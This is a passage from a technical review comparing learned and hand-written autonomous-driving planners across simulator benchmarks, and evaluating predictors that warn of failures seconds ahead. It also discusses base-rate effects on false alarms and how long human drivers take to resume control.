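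All sixteen textbook planners collided less often per simulated step than UniAD's planner, including the seven with lower overall scores. But a step is a unit of time, and most of the textbook planners drove more slowly and covered less distance, so comparing collisions per unit of distance would be fairer.

Look also compared planned paths with recorded human drives in an open-loop test, where the ranking of the planners depended on how collisions were counted. When a coarse box represented the car, the most accurate textbook planner collided in 0.75% of cases and UniAD's planner in 0.28%. With the car's true outline, the order reversed, with the textbook planner at 0.14% and UniAD's at 0.53%. Most of the extra collisions counted with the coarse box came from two scenes in which the car was standing still.

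The swap involved one end-to-end model, designed in 2023, and newer ones may have better planners. On the same 436 scenarios, a learned model called WA-JEPA scored 44.9, above every textbook planner, although it also has its own perception. HUGSIM inserts only cars, so the results don't cover inserted pedestrians or cyclists. Its scenarios are variations on a limited number of scenes, so the true margins of error are wider than those in the table. HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which may raise the score of a planner that searches freely for a way round obstacles. On nuPlan, which does penalise it, such searches usually scored worse than simply following the route.

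### Mosaic and failures that overlap

If learned and hand-written planners fail in different situations, a system that runs both could avoid most of the failures of each. Le Large and colleagues' hybrid planner, Mosaic, allows a rough test of this. It checks the paths of PDM-Closed and refined FlowDrive for collisions and chooses between them. The table gives the results on the ordinary set in reactive traffic.

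| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its own check | 25 | 35 | 92.2 |
| Refined FlowDrive with its own check | 25 | 32 | 93.0 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's check | 17 | 28 | 92.4 |
| Refined FlowDrive with Mosaic's check | 15 | 23 | 93.4 |
| Both planners with Mosaic's check | 16 | 17 | 94.2 |

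Mosaic had 16 collisions, compared with 25 for each planner alone, because its check is stricter, not because it combines two planners. The table shows that each planner alone, when given Mosaic's check, had about as few collisions as the two together. The original checks worked only below 5 metres per second and braked at about 4 metres per second squared, while Mosaic's works at any speed and brakes about twice as hard.

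Stronger braking also has less of a downside in nuPlan than it would on the road, because the score doesn't count collisions in which another car hits the braking vehicle from behind.

Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 remaining collisions and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them. Five of those ten scenarios started in a collision or just before one, and the other five contained false or unstable objects in the recorded data. If those ten collisions also occurred with each original planner, avoidable collisions fell from 15 to 6, a larger proportional drop than in total collisions.

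The second planner did help in other ways. With both planners, 17 scenarios scored zero for any reason, compared with 28 and 23 for the single planners with the same check. In ten interPlan scenarios with crashed cars in the road, each planner alone scored zero and the two together scored 30, presumably because switching between them allowed a route that neither found alone.

The step-by-step record measures overlap more directly. PDM-Closed's path failed the collision check in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive's in 0.37%. If these failures were unrelated, both would fail together in about 0.0017% of steps, or roughly 3 of the 166,806. They failed together in 197 steps, or 0.12%, about 70 times as often. When FlowDrive's path failed, PDM-Closed's also failed about a third of the time.

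The planners failed on the same scenarios far more often than they would have by chance, but when one had no acceptable path, the other usually did. Some overlap is inevitable, because both planners start from the same position and some situations are dangerous whatever the car does. Multiplying the two failure rates would underestimate the risk of a joint failure by a factor of about 70.

Mosaic can't show how much the failures of purely learned and hand-written planners overlap, because its "learned" planner includes hand-written refinement and originally had the same emergency check as PDM-Closed. The shared check misses the same sudden swerves for both planners. A purely learned planner might share fewer failures with PDM-Closed, though it would probably also have more of its own.

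### From the simulator to the street

A collision count from nuPlan can't be turned into a crash rate. Twenty-five at-fault collisions in 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds amount to one every 11 minutes, which is implausibly high for real driving. The sets include many scenario types in equal or nearly equal numbers, regardless of how often each occurs on the road, and nuPlan has no weights like those of importance sampling to correct for this. At most, the results might show which planner is better.

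Even the ranking may not carry over from one simulator to another. Look ran the same sixteen textbook planners on both nuPlan and HUGSIM. The best on nuPlan's ordinary set came seventh on HUGSIM, and the best on HUGSIM came tenth on nuPlan. The rank correlation across all sixteen is about 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Many scores are close together, which makes the order unstable. The planners also had a detailed map and accurate positions in nuPlan but not in HUGSIM. Real cars don't have perfect inputs either, so a high nuPlan score is weak evidence about how a planner would rank on the road.

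Dauner and colleagues list further differences from real driving. PDM-Closed needs a detailed map and precise perception, which may not be available. When a planner drives faster than the recorded human did, objects can appear suddenly in front of the car, because the simulator includes only objects the recording vehicle had detected by then. This penalises fast planners for crashes that might never happen on the road.

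Experiments with indoor robots suggest that end-to-end models may lose the most performance when moved from simulation to the real world. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2023), Gervet, Chintala and colleagues sent robots to find household objects in six unfamiliar homes. An end-to-end network succeeded 77% of the time in simulation but only 23% in the real homes, because real camera images looked too different from simulated ones. A modular system with learned parts succeeded 90% of the time in the real homes. It first turned the images into a map of labelled objects, which looks much the same in simulation and in reality.

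A slow robot in a living room differs greatly from a car in traffic, and the result concerns images more than planning. A learned planner that receives boxes and lanes instead of images, as in nuPlan, avoids most of this problem, but it may still have adapted to how simulated drivers behave. CaRL trained among cars driven by IDM, and its score in the densest lane-change scenarios fell from 66 to 29 when SMART drove the other cars instead.

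For a direct test, researchers could install several planners of both kinds in identical cars, drive them over the same streets with test drivers, and compare the planners' ranking on the road with their ranking in simulation. They would not need to drive enough miles to measure crash rates. They could start by replaying each risky moment from the road in the simulator to see whether the planner makes the same mistake there.

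## How a failure is predicted seconds before it happens

A failure predictor has to raise an alarm before a failure happens, using only the data available at that moment, whereas crash counts and simulator scores record failures afterward. The best recent predictors catch about 40% to 80% of failures in simulation, usually one to two and a half seconds ahead, with false alarms in roughly 5% of safe moments. It isn't yet clear whether they work better on learned planners or hand-written ones.

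### Labels, scores and alarms

Developers start with recordings of a system's driving, some of which end in a failure. They choose a time window W, typically two or three seconds, and label every moment t in the recordings:

y(t) = 1 if a failure happens within W seconds after t, otherwise 0

Researchers label each moment of driving 1 if a failure follows within a fixed time window, and 0 otherwise. They train a model to give high scores to moments labeled 1 and low scores to the rest, then choose a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A short window leaves the fallback little time to act, while a long one labels moments as dangerous before anything has started to go wrong.

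Suppose a car hits a parked van 14 seconds into a drive, the predictor outputs one score per second, and the window is three seconds. Seconds 11, 12 and 13 get the label 1, and the predictor gives them scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The ten earlier seconds get the label 0. The predictor gives a score of 0.8 to one of them, when the car passes a cyclist, 0.4 to another, 0.3 to two more, and 0.2 or less to the other six.

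| Alarm threshold | Correct alarms | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 0% | 100% | 1 second |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 10% | 67% | 2 seconds |
| 0.45 | 3 | 1 | 100% | 10% | 75% | 3 seconds |
| 0.25 | 3 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 43% | 3 seconds |

Lead time here is the time from the first correct alarm to the crash. The alarm for the cyclist, ten seconds before the crash, doesn't count because it was unrelated to the crash.

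The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous moment scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. In the example, the dangerous moment scores higher in 28 of the 30 possible pairs, so the area is 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The area under the precision-recall curve is approximately the average of the precision values measured each time another dangerous moment is caught, here (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.81. Random guessing would give an area equal to the share of moments that are dangerous, here 3/13, or 0.23.

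If the drive had ten times as many safe moments with the same mix of scores, the ROC area would still be 0.93. But ten safe moments would score 0.8, and the precision-recall area would fall to 0.47. A precision-recall area is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of dangerous moments in the test.

Recall can also be measured over individual moments or over whole failures. At a threshold of 0.85, the predictor flags only a third of the dangerous moments, but it still gives a warning before the crash. Studies often report both figures, and two predictors can rank differently on each.

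### Predictors that watch from outside

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to choose the steering angle and speed from a front camera, then trained a similar network to predict the first one's failures. They split about 150,000 recorded sequences from Swiss roads into three equal sets, using the first to train the driving network, the second to train the predictor and the third to test both. The predictor needed its own set because a driving network makes unusually few mistakes on the recordings it learned from.

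The driving network never controlled a car. A "failure" meant that its steering or speed differed too much from the human driver's at some point in the next two seconds. Under the loosest definition, the limits were 10 degrees of steering wheel angle and 5 km/h. This definition counts harmless differences as failures. Many of these failures happened at intersections, partly because the network didn't have the driver's route, so a predictor could do well just by recognizing intersections.

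Hecker and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a human took over for the 25% of driving with the highest predicted risk. Under the loosest definition, they report a "safety gain" of 153.7% over handing control to the human at regular intervals. If the gain refers to the number of failures that remain, using the predictor would prevent about 70% of failures under the loosest definition and about 37% under the tightest, compared with 25% for regular handovers.

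Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and BMW used real disengagements instead. TUM's 2021 press release, *New early warning system for self-driving cars*, reported that their predictor was more than 85% accurate up to seven seconds ahead. The underlying paper, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020), gives that figure with a false-alarm rate of 20%, which the press release omits.

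*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) describes the data in more detail. Six months of BMW test drives near Munich provided 2,549 ten-second clips that ended in a disengagement, triggered by either the driver or the car. Kuhn added the same number of randomly chosen clips of uninterrupted driving, making about 14 hours in total. Training used 80% of the clips and tuning used 10%, which left 255 of each kind for the test.

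Kuhn trained separate networks on three kinds of input:

- **Vehicle motion**, meaning speed, steering angle, turning rate, and forward and sideways acceleration. This network was 78.8% accurate.
- **Camera images**, reduced to the differences between frames a second apart so that moving objects stand out. This one was 85.1% accurate.
- **The car's planned paths**, which gave an accuracy of 79.6%.

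Combining all three raised the accuracy to 89.1%. The combined predictor predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate below 15%.

Since half the clips ended in a disengagement, guessing would have been 50% accurate. Disengagements are much rarer in ordinary driving, so most alarms on the road could be false even if the recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

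Because the successful clips were chosen at random, they also weren't matched for speed with the disengagement clips, in which the cars drove more slowly on average. The motion-based network made most of its mistakes on slow successful clips and fast disengagement clips, so it may partly have learned to distinguish busy streets from open roads. The camera-based network may have done the same, since it already recognized over 82% of the disengagement clips seven seconds ahead, when a car travelling at 50 km/h would still have been almost 100 metres from where the disengagement happened.

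A warning about a difficult stretch of road can be useful, but it is closer to a forecast of the failure rate there than to a prediction of a particular failure. Comparing each disengagement with successful drives through the same junction at a similar speed would show how well the predictor identifies individual failures.

Learning from recorded failures clearly helped. Kuhn tested two methods that don't need them. One measured how far the car's steering differed from that of a separately trained network, and was 57% accurate on the same clips. The other measured how much five such networks differed from each other, and was 63% accurate.

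A predictor like this can be trained for any planner, learned or hand-written, because it works without access to the planner's internals. Eckehard Steinbach, who led the project, told TUM that "we completely ignore what the car thinks". That applies to the 2020 version, which used only motion and images, before planned paths were added as an input.

### Reading the plan

A car's plan can change before its motion does. Kuhn gives the example of a car that drives straight towards an obstacle while planning a different way round it at every step. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, from the same project, used more than 2,600 disengagements to train a network to find such patterns. The network was only slightly more accurate using the planned paths (79.6%) than using the car's motion (78.8%).

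Another method compares the plan with the forecasts for other road users. End-to-end models usually forecast several possible paths for each vehicle, with a probability for each. A simple check raises an alarm when the planned path comes close to a likely forecast position. In *CATPlan*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this check on end-to-end models, including UniAD, the model in Look's planner experiment. The check did little better than guessing, which they suggest was because the forecasts were inaccurate and the probabilities unreliable. A planner is most likely to avoid the collisions that an accurate forecast would reveal, so those that remain probably involve wrong forecasts.

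The CATPlan predictor takes as input the internal lists of numbers that the driving model uses to compute its plan and forecasts. A small network combines these lists and outputs the probability that the plan will lead to a collision.

| Test | Plans labelled as collisions | Simple check: ROC area | Simple check: precision-recall area | CATPlan: ROC area | CATPlan: precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
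| Simulated dangerous scenes | 46% | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Real recordings, UniAD | 8% | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Real recordings, VAD | 6% | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

CATPlan's precision-recall area is highest in the simulated scenes, but guessing would score 0.46 there. On the real recordings with UniAD, its area is 0.37, more than four times what guessing would score. CATPlan raises slightly more false alarms than correct ones when it is set to catch half of the collisions in plans from VAD, another end-to-end model.

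In the real recordings, a "collision" means that the planned path came within a safety distance of where another road user later drove. No car crashed in these recordings, and the other road user might have reacted if the car had followed the planned path.

CATPlan also inherits the model's perception errors. In one simulated scene, UniAD failed to detect a bus straight ahead, so CATPlan received no information about it and raised no alarm. CATPlan's accuracy also depended on how similar the test scenes were to the training scenes. It was almost perfect when both came from the same recorded sequence, so Xiong and colleagues had to use different sequences for training and testing to get a meaningful result.

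Other checks focus on forecast errors that would affect the plan. If a car is about to pass a parked van, a wrong forecast for an oncoming car matters a lot, but one for a car far behind may not matter. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) adapted two such methods to compare with their own predictor. Task-Aware Risk varies the nearby traffic and estimates how much this would endanger the current plan. Task-Relevant Failure Detection compares the plan's penalty score in the forecast scene with its score in alternative scenes. The adapted versions had ROC areas of only 0.50 to 0.68 on three end-to-end models, though the original methods might do better with the inputs they were designed for.

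### Reading the inside of an end-to-end model

Liang and colleagues' predictor, the Structured Representation Probe (SRP), relies entirely on the internal numbers of an end-to-end model. Such a model typically keeps one list of numbers, called a token, for each nearby road user, for each piece of the map and for its own intended motion. SRP gives each token a risk score, which is a weighted sum of its numbers:

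ℓ = w · x + b

Here x is the token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. SRP has one set of weights for road users, another for map elements and a third for the car's own motion. It then combines the scores of all N tokens:

g = τ · log[(1/N) · Σ exp(ℓ / τ)]

The constant τ is normally 1. A final step converts g into a number between 0 and 1, and a number above the threshold triggers an alarm.

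The formula stops many harmless tokens from hiding one dangerous one. Suppose the parked van's token scores 3 and the other nine tokens score −4. A plain average would be −3.3, which converts to a risk of 0.04. SRP's formula gives 0.71, which converts to a risk of 0.67. Dividing by N keeps the risk from rising just because a street has more vehicles on it.

Liang and colleagues tested SRP in the CARLA simulator on the end-to-end models DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD. Failures included collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and leaving the route. The prediction window was two seconds. For each model, they trained SRP on that model's drives along 132 routes, used 44 more routes to choose settings, and tested on another 44. They did not change the driving model, and SRP added less than 3% to its computing time.

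The strongest baseline was temporal consistency, which measures how much the car's plans and controls have changed recently. In the table, a failure counts as caught if at least one alarm came within the window before it.

| Model | Predictor | ROC area | Precision-recall area | Failures caught, threshold chosen on the test routes | Failures caught, threshold fixed beforehand | False-alarm rate with the fixed threshold |
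|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | SRP | 0.833 | 0.261 | 49.7% | 43.7% | 5.2% |
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 0.127 | 50.5% | 60.1% | 4.3% |
| UniAD | SRP | 0.868 | 0.339 | 72.5% | 76.5% | 5.7% |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 0.167 | 57.3% | 55.7% | 4.8% |
| VAD | SRP | 0.853 | 0.320 | 71.3% | 81.2% | 5.8% |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 0.131 | 72.3% | 69.8% | 4.4% |

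SRP has the larger area under both curves on all three models, but its precision is low. On DriveTransformer, a baseline that did no better than guessing had a precision-recall area of 0.08, which suggests that about 8% of moments were dangerous. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, SRP flagged 30% of the dangerous moments, so about a third of its alarms would have been correct.

For the first of the two columns of failures caught, Liang and colleagues chose each threshold on the test routes to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Developers can't do this for a real car because they have to set the threshold before they know which failures will happen. With thresholds fixed beforehand, SRP caught more failures than temporal consistency on UniAD and VAD but fewer on DriveTransformer. The test counts at most one failure on each of the 44 routes, so the gap on DriveTransformer is at most seven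 failures.

On DriveTransformer, SRP with its fixed threshold flagged 26% of dangerous moments and temporal consistency only 13%. Temporal consistency still caught more failures, so its alarms must have been spread more thinly across them. Counting a failure as caught after a single alarm favours scattered alarms. A predictor that checked 20 times a second and raised an alarm at random in 5% of checks would raise at least one in 87% of two-second windows. A fallback that waited for several alarms in a row might therefore do better with SRP. When SRP caught a failure, its first alarm came about 1.4 seconds ahead on average, compared with 1.2 for temporal consistency.

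Part of SRP's advantage may come from its training rather than its inputs. During training, it also learned to distinguish collisions with moving objects, collisions with stationary objects and rule violations. Without this extra task, its area under the precision-recall curve on DriveTransformer fell from 0.261 to 0.224. A simple classifier trained on the temporal consistency measurements reached 0.231. The two predictors differ in several ways, but their similar scores suggest that changes in the plan contain much of the same information as the internal tokens, at least for DriveTransformer.

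SRP also worked on 220 unfamiliar routes. Using the original thresholds, it caught between 69% and 72% of the three models' failures, with false-alarm rates between 2.7% and 6.4%. Liang and colleagues report no baseline results for those routes, so the larger test doesn't settle the disagreement over DriveTransformer.

### Monitoring the modules of Baidu Apollo

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, built a predictor for Baidu's modular Apollo system. It reads the output of four modules: the detected objects, their forecast paths, the planned path, and the steering, throttle and brake commands. A small network combines the last ten readings and estimates whether the car will crash within three seconds. The three-second window comes from studies of seat belts that tighten before a crash.

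Apollo ran in CARLA with its own perception, so perception errors could contribute to crashes. In one test scenario, other vehicles cut in on a highway, and in the other, Apollo had to cross paths with turning and crossing traffic at an intersection. There were 25 crashes in 100 highway runs and 92 in 177 intersection runs. About 2.7% of highway moments and 8.7% of intersection moments were within three seconds of a crash.

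The comparison included two hand-written checks, one based on time-to-collision and the other on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances. A third predictor, SelfOracle, raised an alarm when the camera images looked unlike its training images. The table gives recall per moment, at a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Predictor | Highway: recall | Highway: precision | Highway: precision-recall area | Intersection: recall | Intersection: precision | Intersection: precision-recall area |
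|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 23% | 13% | 0.08 | 22% | 33% | 0.19 |
| RSS | 32% | 16% | 0.11 | 27% | 37% | 0.23 |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 16% | 0.13 | 53% | 50% | 0.49 |
| EvoEye, initial version | 47% | 20% | 0.21 | 76% | 56% | 0.75 |
| EvoEye, after extra training | 54% | 24% | 0.27 | 78% | 56% | 0.77 |

The initial version's area under the ROC curve was 0.87 on the highway and 0.97 at the intersection. When Cheng and colleagues required three alarms in a row, its average lead time was 2.3 seconds on the highway and 2.5 seconds at the intersection.

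Requiring consecutive alarms changed the ranking of the predictors. On the highway, SelfOracle gave at least one alarm before 97% of crashes, compared with 81% for the initial version of EvoEye. When Cheng and colleagues required ten alarms in a row, SelfOracle predicted 12% of the crashes and EvoEye 35%. This suggests that scattered alarms can make a predictor look better than it is.

For the extra training, a search program looked for situations in which the predictor was wrong. It either slightly changed an earlier simulated run or replaced it with a random new one. It was more likely to make slight changes in areas where the predictor had made large errors and the program had done few runs. After every ten runs, the researchers retrained the predictor on all the data, and repeated this five times.

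The gains were modest. Highway recall rose by 7 percentage points, but it varied by about 8 points (one standard deviation) across three trainings of the initial version. Adding randomly chosen runs instead raised highway recall by 4 points. The search helped more on crashes that the initial version had missed. For those, recall rose from 25% to 40% on the highway and from 35% to 47% at the intersection, compared with 29% and 41% when random runs were added.

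### Do hand-written planners fail more predictably?

In principle, a hand-written planner should be easier to monitor because engineers know its rules and assumptions. An alarm could go off when all of PDM-Closed's proposals score zero, as in Distelzweig and colleagues' hybrid, or when an oncoming car appears while Autoware's avoidance module is swerving. Neither alarm needs training data, and a person can check why each one went off.

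A program can also monitor an assumption directly, such as PDM-Closed's assumption that other road users will keep the same speed and direction. It could compare each road user's forecast position with their actual position half a second later to detect when the assumption is failing. But if a driver suddenly swerves at the car, half a second may be too long to wait. These alarms also cover only the weaknesses that engineers have thought of.

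A learned planner has no list of rules, and its internal numbers have no obvious meaning, so a predictor has to learn from recorded failures which patterns in those numbers signal danger. But the numbers may include information that a hand-written planner never receives, such as whether a van's hazard lights are flashing.

None of these studies ran the same predictor on both kinds of planner. The nearest comparison is between SRP on end-to-end models and EvoEye on Apollo, whose published planner relies on search and optimization. Cheng and colleagues describe Apollo as modular but don't say whether the planner in their version was hand-written. EvoEye's ROC areas were 0.87 and 0.97, and SRP's were 0.83 to 0.87, but the difference doesn't show that Apollo's failures are more predictable.

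One reason is that the tests used different windows, failures and traffic. When Liang and colleagues lengthened the test window from one second to three without retraining SRP, its precision-recall area on DriveTransformer rose from 0.18 to 0.32, but its ROC area fell from 0.86 to 0.80. The traffic matters even more. With the same driving system, EvoEye's precision-recall area was 0.21 on the highway and 0.75 at the intersection. That gap is far larger than the one between SRP's results on the three end-to-end models.

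Cheng and colleagues' results show that simple rules aren't enough to predict a modular system's crashes. Time-to-collision and RSS did poorly on Apollo, much as the plan-against-forecast check did on end-to-end models. Time-to-collision and RSS check whether the surrounding traffic looks dangerous, not whether the planner's own assumptions have failed. An alarm based on those assumptions might do better.

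The two studies also differ on which information is most useful. For Apollo, a predictor using only the forecasts had areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.24 and 0.73 in the two scenarios, compared with 0.12 and 0.54 for one using only the planned path. For DriveTransformer, the tokens for the car's own motion mattered most. Retraining SRP without them cut the share of failures caught from 50% to 31%, while leaving out the tokens for other road users made almost no difference. The results may differ because the motion tokens already combine information about the traffic with the model's plan, whereas Apollo's finished path is just a series of positions.

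Predictability may depend more on the hazard than on the planner. SRP gave more warning on routes where the car hit something stationary or broke a rule than on routes where it collided with a moving road user. Look's best textbook planner likewise had no advantage against cars that steered at it. If a planner avoids the foreseeable crashes, most of those that remain are sudden, so its failures may be harder to predict even though it is safer.

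Look's experiment could be extended to test this. Researchers would run a learned planner and a textbook planner on the same perception model and scenarios, then train the same kind of predictor on each planner's failures. At first, the predictors would use only the camera images, the car's motion and the planned path, which are available for both planners. The researchers would compare recall for each type of hazard, at the same false-alarm rate and with equal numbers of training failures, to separate the effect of the planner from the effect of the hazards it fails on. They would then add the textbook planner's violated constraints and the learned planner's internal tokens to find out which design provides more useful warning signs.

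A hand-written planner's failure alarms could still be easier to maintain through software updates. An engineer can keep an alarm based on a known rule until that rule changes. Retraining an end-to-end model can change the meaning of all its internal numbers, so a predictor like SRP would need retraining on failures of the new version, which will take longer to collect if that version is safer.

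## What a predictor's accuracy means for safety

More than 99% of the alarms from a failure predictor that is 85% accurate can be false, because failures are so rare. Whether the predictor prevents crashes depends on how many false alarms it raises and on what the car or driver does after each alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a predictor performs about as well as the one TUM researchers developed with BMW. It checks each ten-second window of driving, raises an alarm before 85% of failures and raises no alarm in 85% of safe windows. Suppose also that the driving system fails in one window out of 1,000, or about once every 2.8 hours of driving.

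In 1,000 windows, the predictor has an 85% chance of catching the one failure, and it raises about 150 false alarms in the other 999. Only about 0.6% of its alarms are real. An hour contains 360 windows, so the car would produce some 54 false alarms an hour. The general formula is

precision = r · p / [r · p + q · (1 − p)]

Here r is the recall, q is the false-alarm rate, and p is the base rate, the share of windows that contain a failure. For half the alarms to be real at this base rate, q would have to fall from 15% to 0.085%, or about one false alarm every three hours.

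Crashes are much rarer than this. At 10 crashes per million miles and an average speed of 25 mph, a system crashes once every 4,000 hours. The same predictor would raise about 250,000 false alarms for every real one. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, pointed out that even a sensitive warning system with a low chance of a false alarm at any safe moment has this problem.

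Accuracy, the share of windows classified correctly, does not reveal the problem. In the first example, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate but would prevent nothing.

### Test sets with equal numbers of crashes and safe drives

Many tests of collision predictors contain about as many dangerous clips as safe ones, which makes their precision far higher than it would be on the road. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the dashcam company Nexar that use video to predict whether the car carrying the camera is about to crash. The main test set has 672 clips of collisions or near-misses and 672 of normal driving.

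In a comparison of training settings, the model with the preferred setting detected 93.9% of the dangerous clips (its recall), and 78.5% of its alarms were correct (its precision). If half the clips in that comparison were dangerous, the model raised false alarms on about 26% of the safe ones. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, if one clip in 1,000 were dangerous, about 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

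*Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of the predictor lowered the false-alarm rate on the 1,344 clips from 10.9% to 4.6%. The researchers separately report that this version warned of 91.3% of events before they happened. Together, these figures give a precision of about 2% at the same base rate. That is five times the earlier precision, but still means only about one alarm in 50 is real.

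The first BADAS study also contains an example of the base-rate effect. Its open-source model had almost the same ROC area on the balanced test set (0.88) as on DAD, another test set (0.87), but its precision-recall area was 0.86 on the balanced set and 0.66 on DAD. In DAD, only 13 clips show a crash involving the filming car, while 301 show normal driving. The rarity of crashes probably explains much of the difference, though 13 crashes are too few to be sure.

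A predictor also has more chances to be wrong in continuous driving than in a single short clip. In *BADAS-3.0*, Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (2026) tested their newest model on the 1,344 clips. Its average precision was 0.949 when it judged one moment per clip and 0.892 when it judged each clip continuously.

### BATON's limit on false alarms per hour

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more informative measure, which sets a limit on false alarms per hour of driving and counts how many events a predictor catches within that limit. The test uses 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people, partly with level 2 assistance. The recordings contain 1,800 moments when a driver switched the assistance on, which the paper calls handovers, and 1,793 takeovers, when it switched off and the driver resumed control.

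The predictors receive five seconds of data, which can include video of the road and the driver, and estimate whether a switch will happen within the next three seconds. There are three main tasks:

- **Handover prediction** asks whether the driver is about to switch the assistance on.
- **Takeover detection** asks whether the driver is about to take over, and the predictor can see any braking or steering that has already begun.
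- **Takeover anticipation** asks the same question, but hides the pedals and steering inputs and uses only data from at least a second before the driver acts.

A fourth, auxiliary task is to recognize what the car is doing, such as braking or changing lanes. The table gives recall for the strongest model on each main task, tested on drivers who were not in the training data.

| Task | 0.5 false alarms an hour | 1 an hour | 2 an hour | 1 an hour, at least 2 seconds ahead |
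|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover prediction | 4% | 7% | 12% | 4% |
| Takeover detection | 27% | 28% | 32% | 22% |
| Takeover anticipation | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

The gap between detection and anticipation shows that the detector mostly recognizes a takeover already under way. Anticipation remained close to guessing even when Wang and colleagues gave the models up to a minute of earlier data. The 2% figure represents only two of 92 takeovers, but results were similarly poor on another measure in a second set of 160.

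Drivers sometimes take over when the system hasn't failed. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on a separate set of 16,446 real takeovers but includes only 6,206 in its main analysis. It excludes those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, along with unclear cases. A predictor trained on all takeovers would often be predicting where the driver wants to go. BATON's results therefore don't measure how predictable system failures are, but its limit on false alarms would work just as well for a predictor of failures.

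### The crashes that remain

To see what a predictor does for safety, start with f, the number of crashes per million miles without it. The predictor catches a share r of them early enough for the fallback to act, and the fallback prevents a share s of those. It therefore prevents f · r · s crashes. The predictor also raises a false alarms per million miles, and each causes h crashes on average, for instance when the car brakes for no reason and another hits it from behind. The crashes that remain are

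R = f(1 − r · s) + a · h

The next table uses invented figures, all per million miles.

| | Hand-written system | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes without a predictor (f) | 10 | 6 |
| Recall with enough lead time (r) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Success of the fallback (s) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Crashes the fallback fails to prevent | 2.8 | 3.84 |
| False alarms (a) | 2,000 | 500 |
| Crashes caused by false alarms, at h = 0.001 | 2 | 0.5 |
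| Crashes that remain (R) | 4.8 | 4.34 |

Without a predictor, the learned system is safer than the hand-written one. If the learned system's failures are harder to predict, a predictor that raised no false alarms would make the hand-written system safer, with 2.8 crashes against the learned system's 3.84. But when the crashes caused by false alarms are counted, the learned system is again safer.

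Which system is safer depends on h, the number of crashes per false alarm, which is very hard to know. The two systems tie when h is about 0.0007, or one crash per 1,440 false alarms. At lower values of h, the hand-written system is safer. At an h of 0.001, it would be safer only if the fallback worked more than 98% of the time.

The example also assumes far fewer false alarms than current predictors raise. Its 2,000 false alarms per million miles equal one every 20 hours at 25 mph. BATON's limit of one an hour would allow 40,000 per million miles, which would cause 40 crashes at h = 0.001. The hand-written system's predictor prevents 7.2 crashes, so with 40,000 false alarms it would reduce crashes overall only if fewer than one in about 5,600 of them caused a crash.

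In a car with a human driver, f must already include the crashes that the driver prevents without any alarm. Otherwise the formula counts those crashes as prevented by the predictor.

### When the fallback is a human

A human driver acting as the fallback needs time to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking over from automation. It cites an analysis of 520 test cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after a request to make their first deliberate steering or braking movement. The averages for individual test cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and some drivers take much longer than the average.

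A driver's first movement only begins the response. Liang, Calvert and van Lint used several studies that recommended a total warning time to calculate that drivers had an average of 6 seconds left after taking 2.65 seconds to respond, or nearly 9 seconds in total. Researchers often use 7 seconds, which two of the reviewed studies suggest may be too short.

The best recent predictors in simulation usually give one to two and a half seconds' warning. Even if they catch 80% of failures, they could catch almost none early enough for a driver who isn't already watching the road. A developer must therefore measure recall, r, at the lead time the chosen fallback needs. Average lead time isn't enough, because it covers only the failures the predictor caught. In *Beyond the Beep*, the smallest model caught fewer events than the largest (85.5% against 91.3%) but had a longer average lead time (1.46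 seconds against 1.31), probably because it missed the events that developed late.

A model can seem to warn of collisions very early when it is only raising false alarms. In the first BADAS study, two older models gave their first alarm an average of nine or ten seconds before a collision. Trained annotators who watched 726 events typically saw the danger only 1.7 seconds ahead. On the balanced test set, the older models could hardly tell dangerous clips from safe ones, so many of their early alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come before a crash.

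Danger also continues after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Some further decline is inevitable when the gap is already closing, so this doesn't mean that taking over made things worse. But counting a takeover as a success as soon as the driver touches the pedal would overestimate s.

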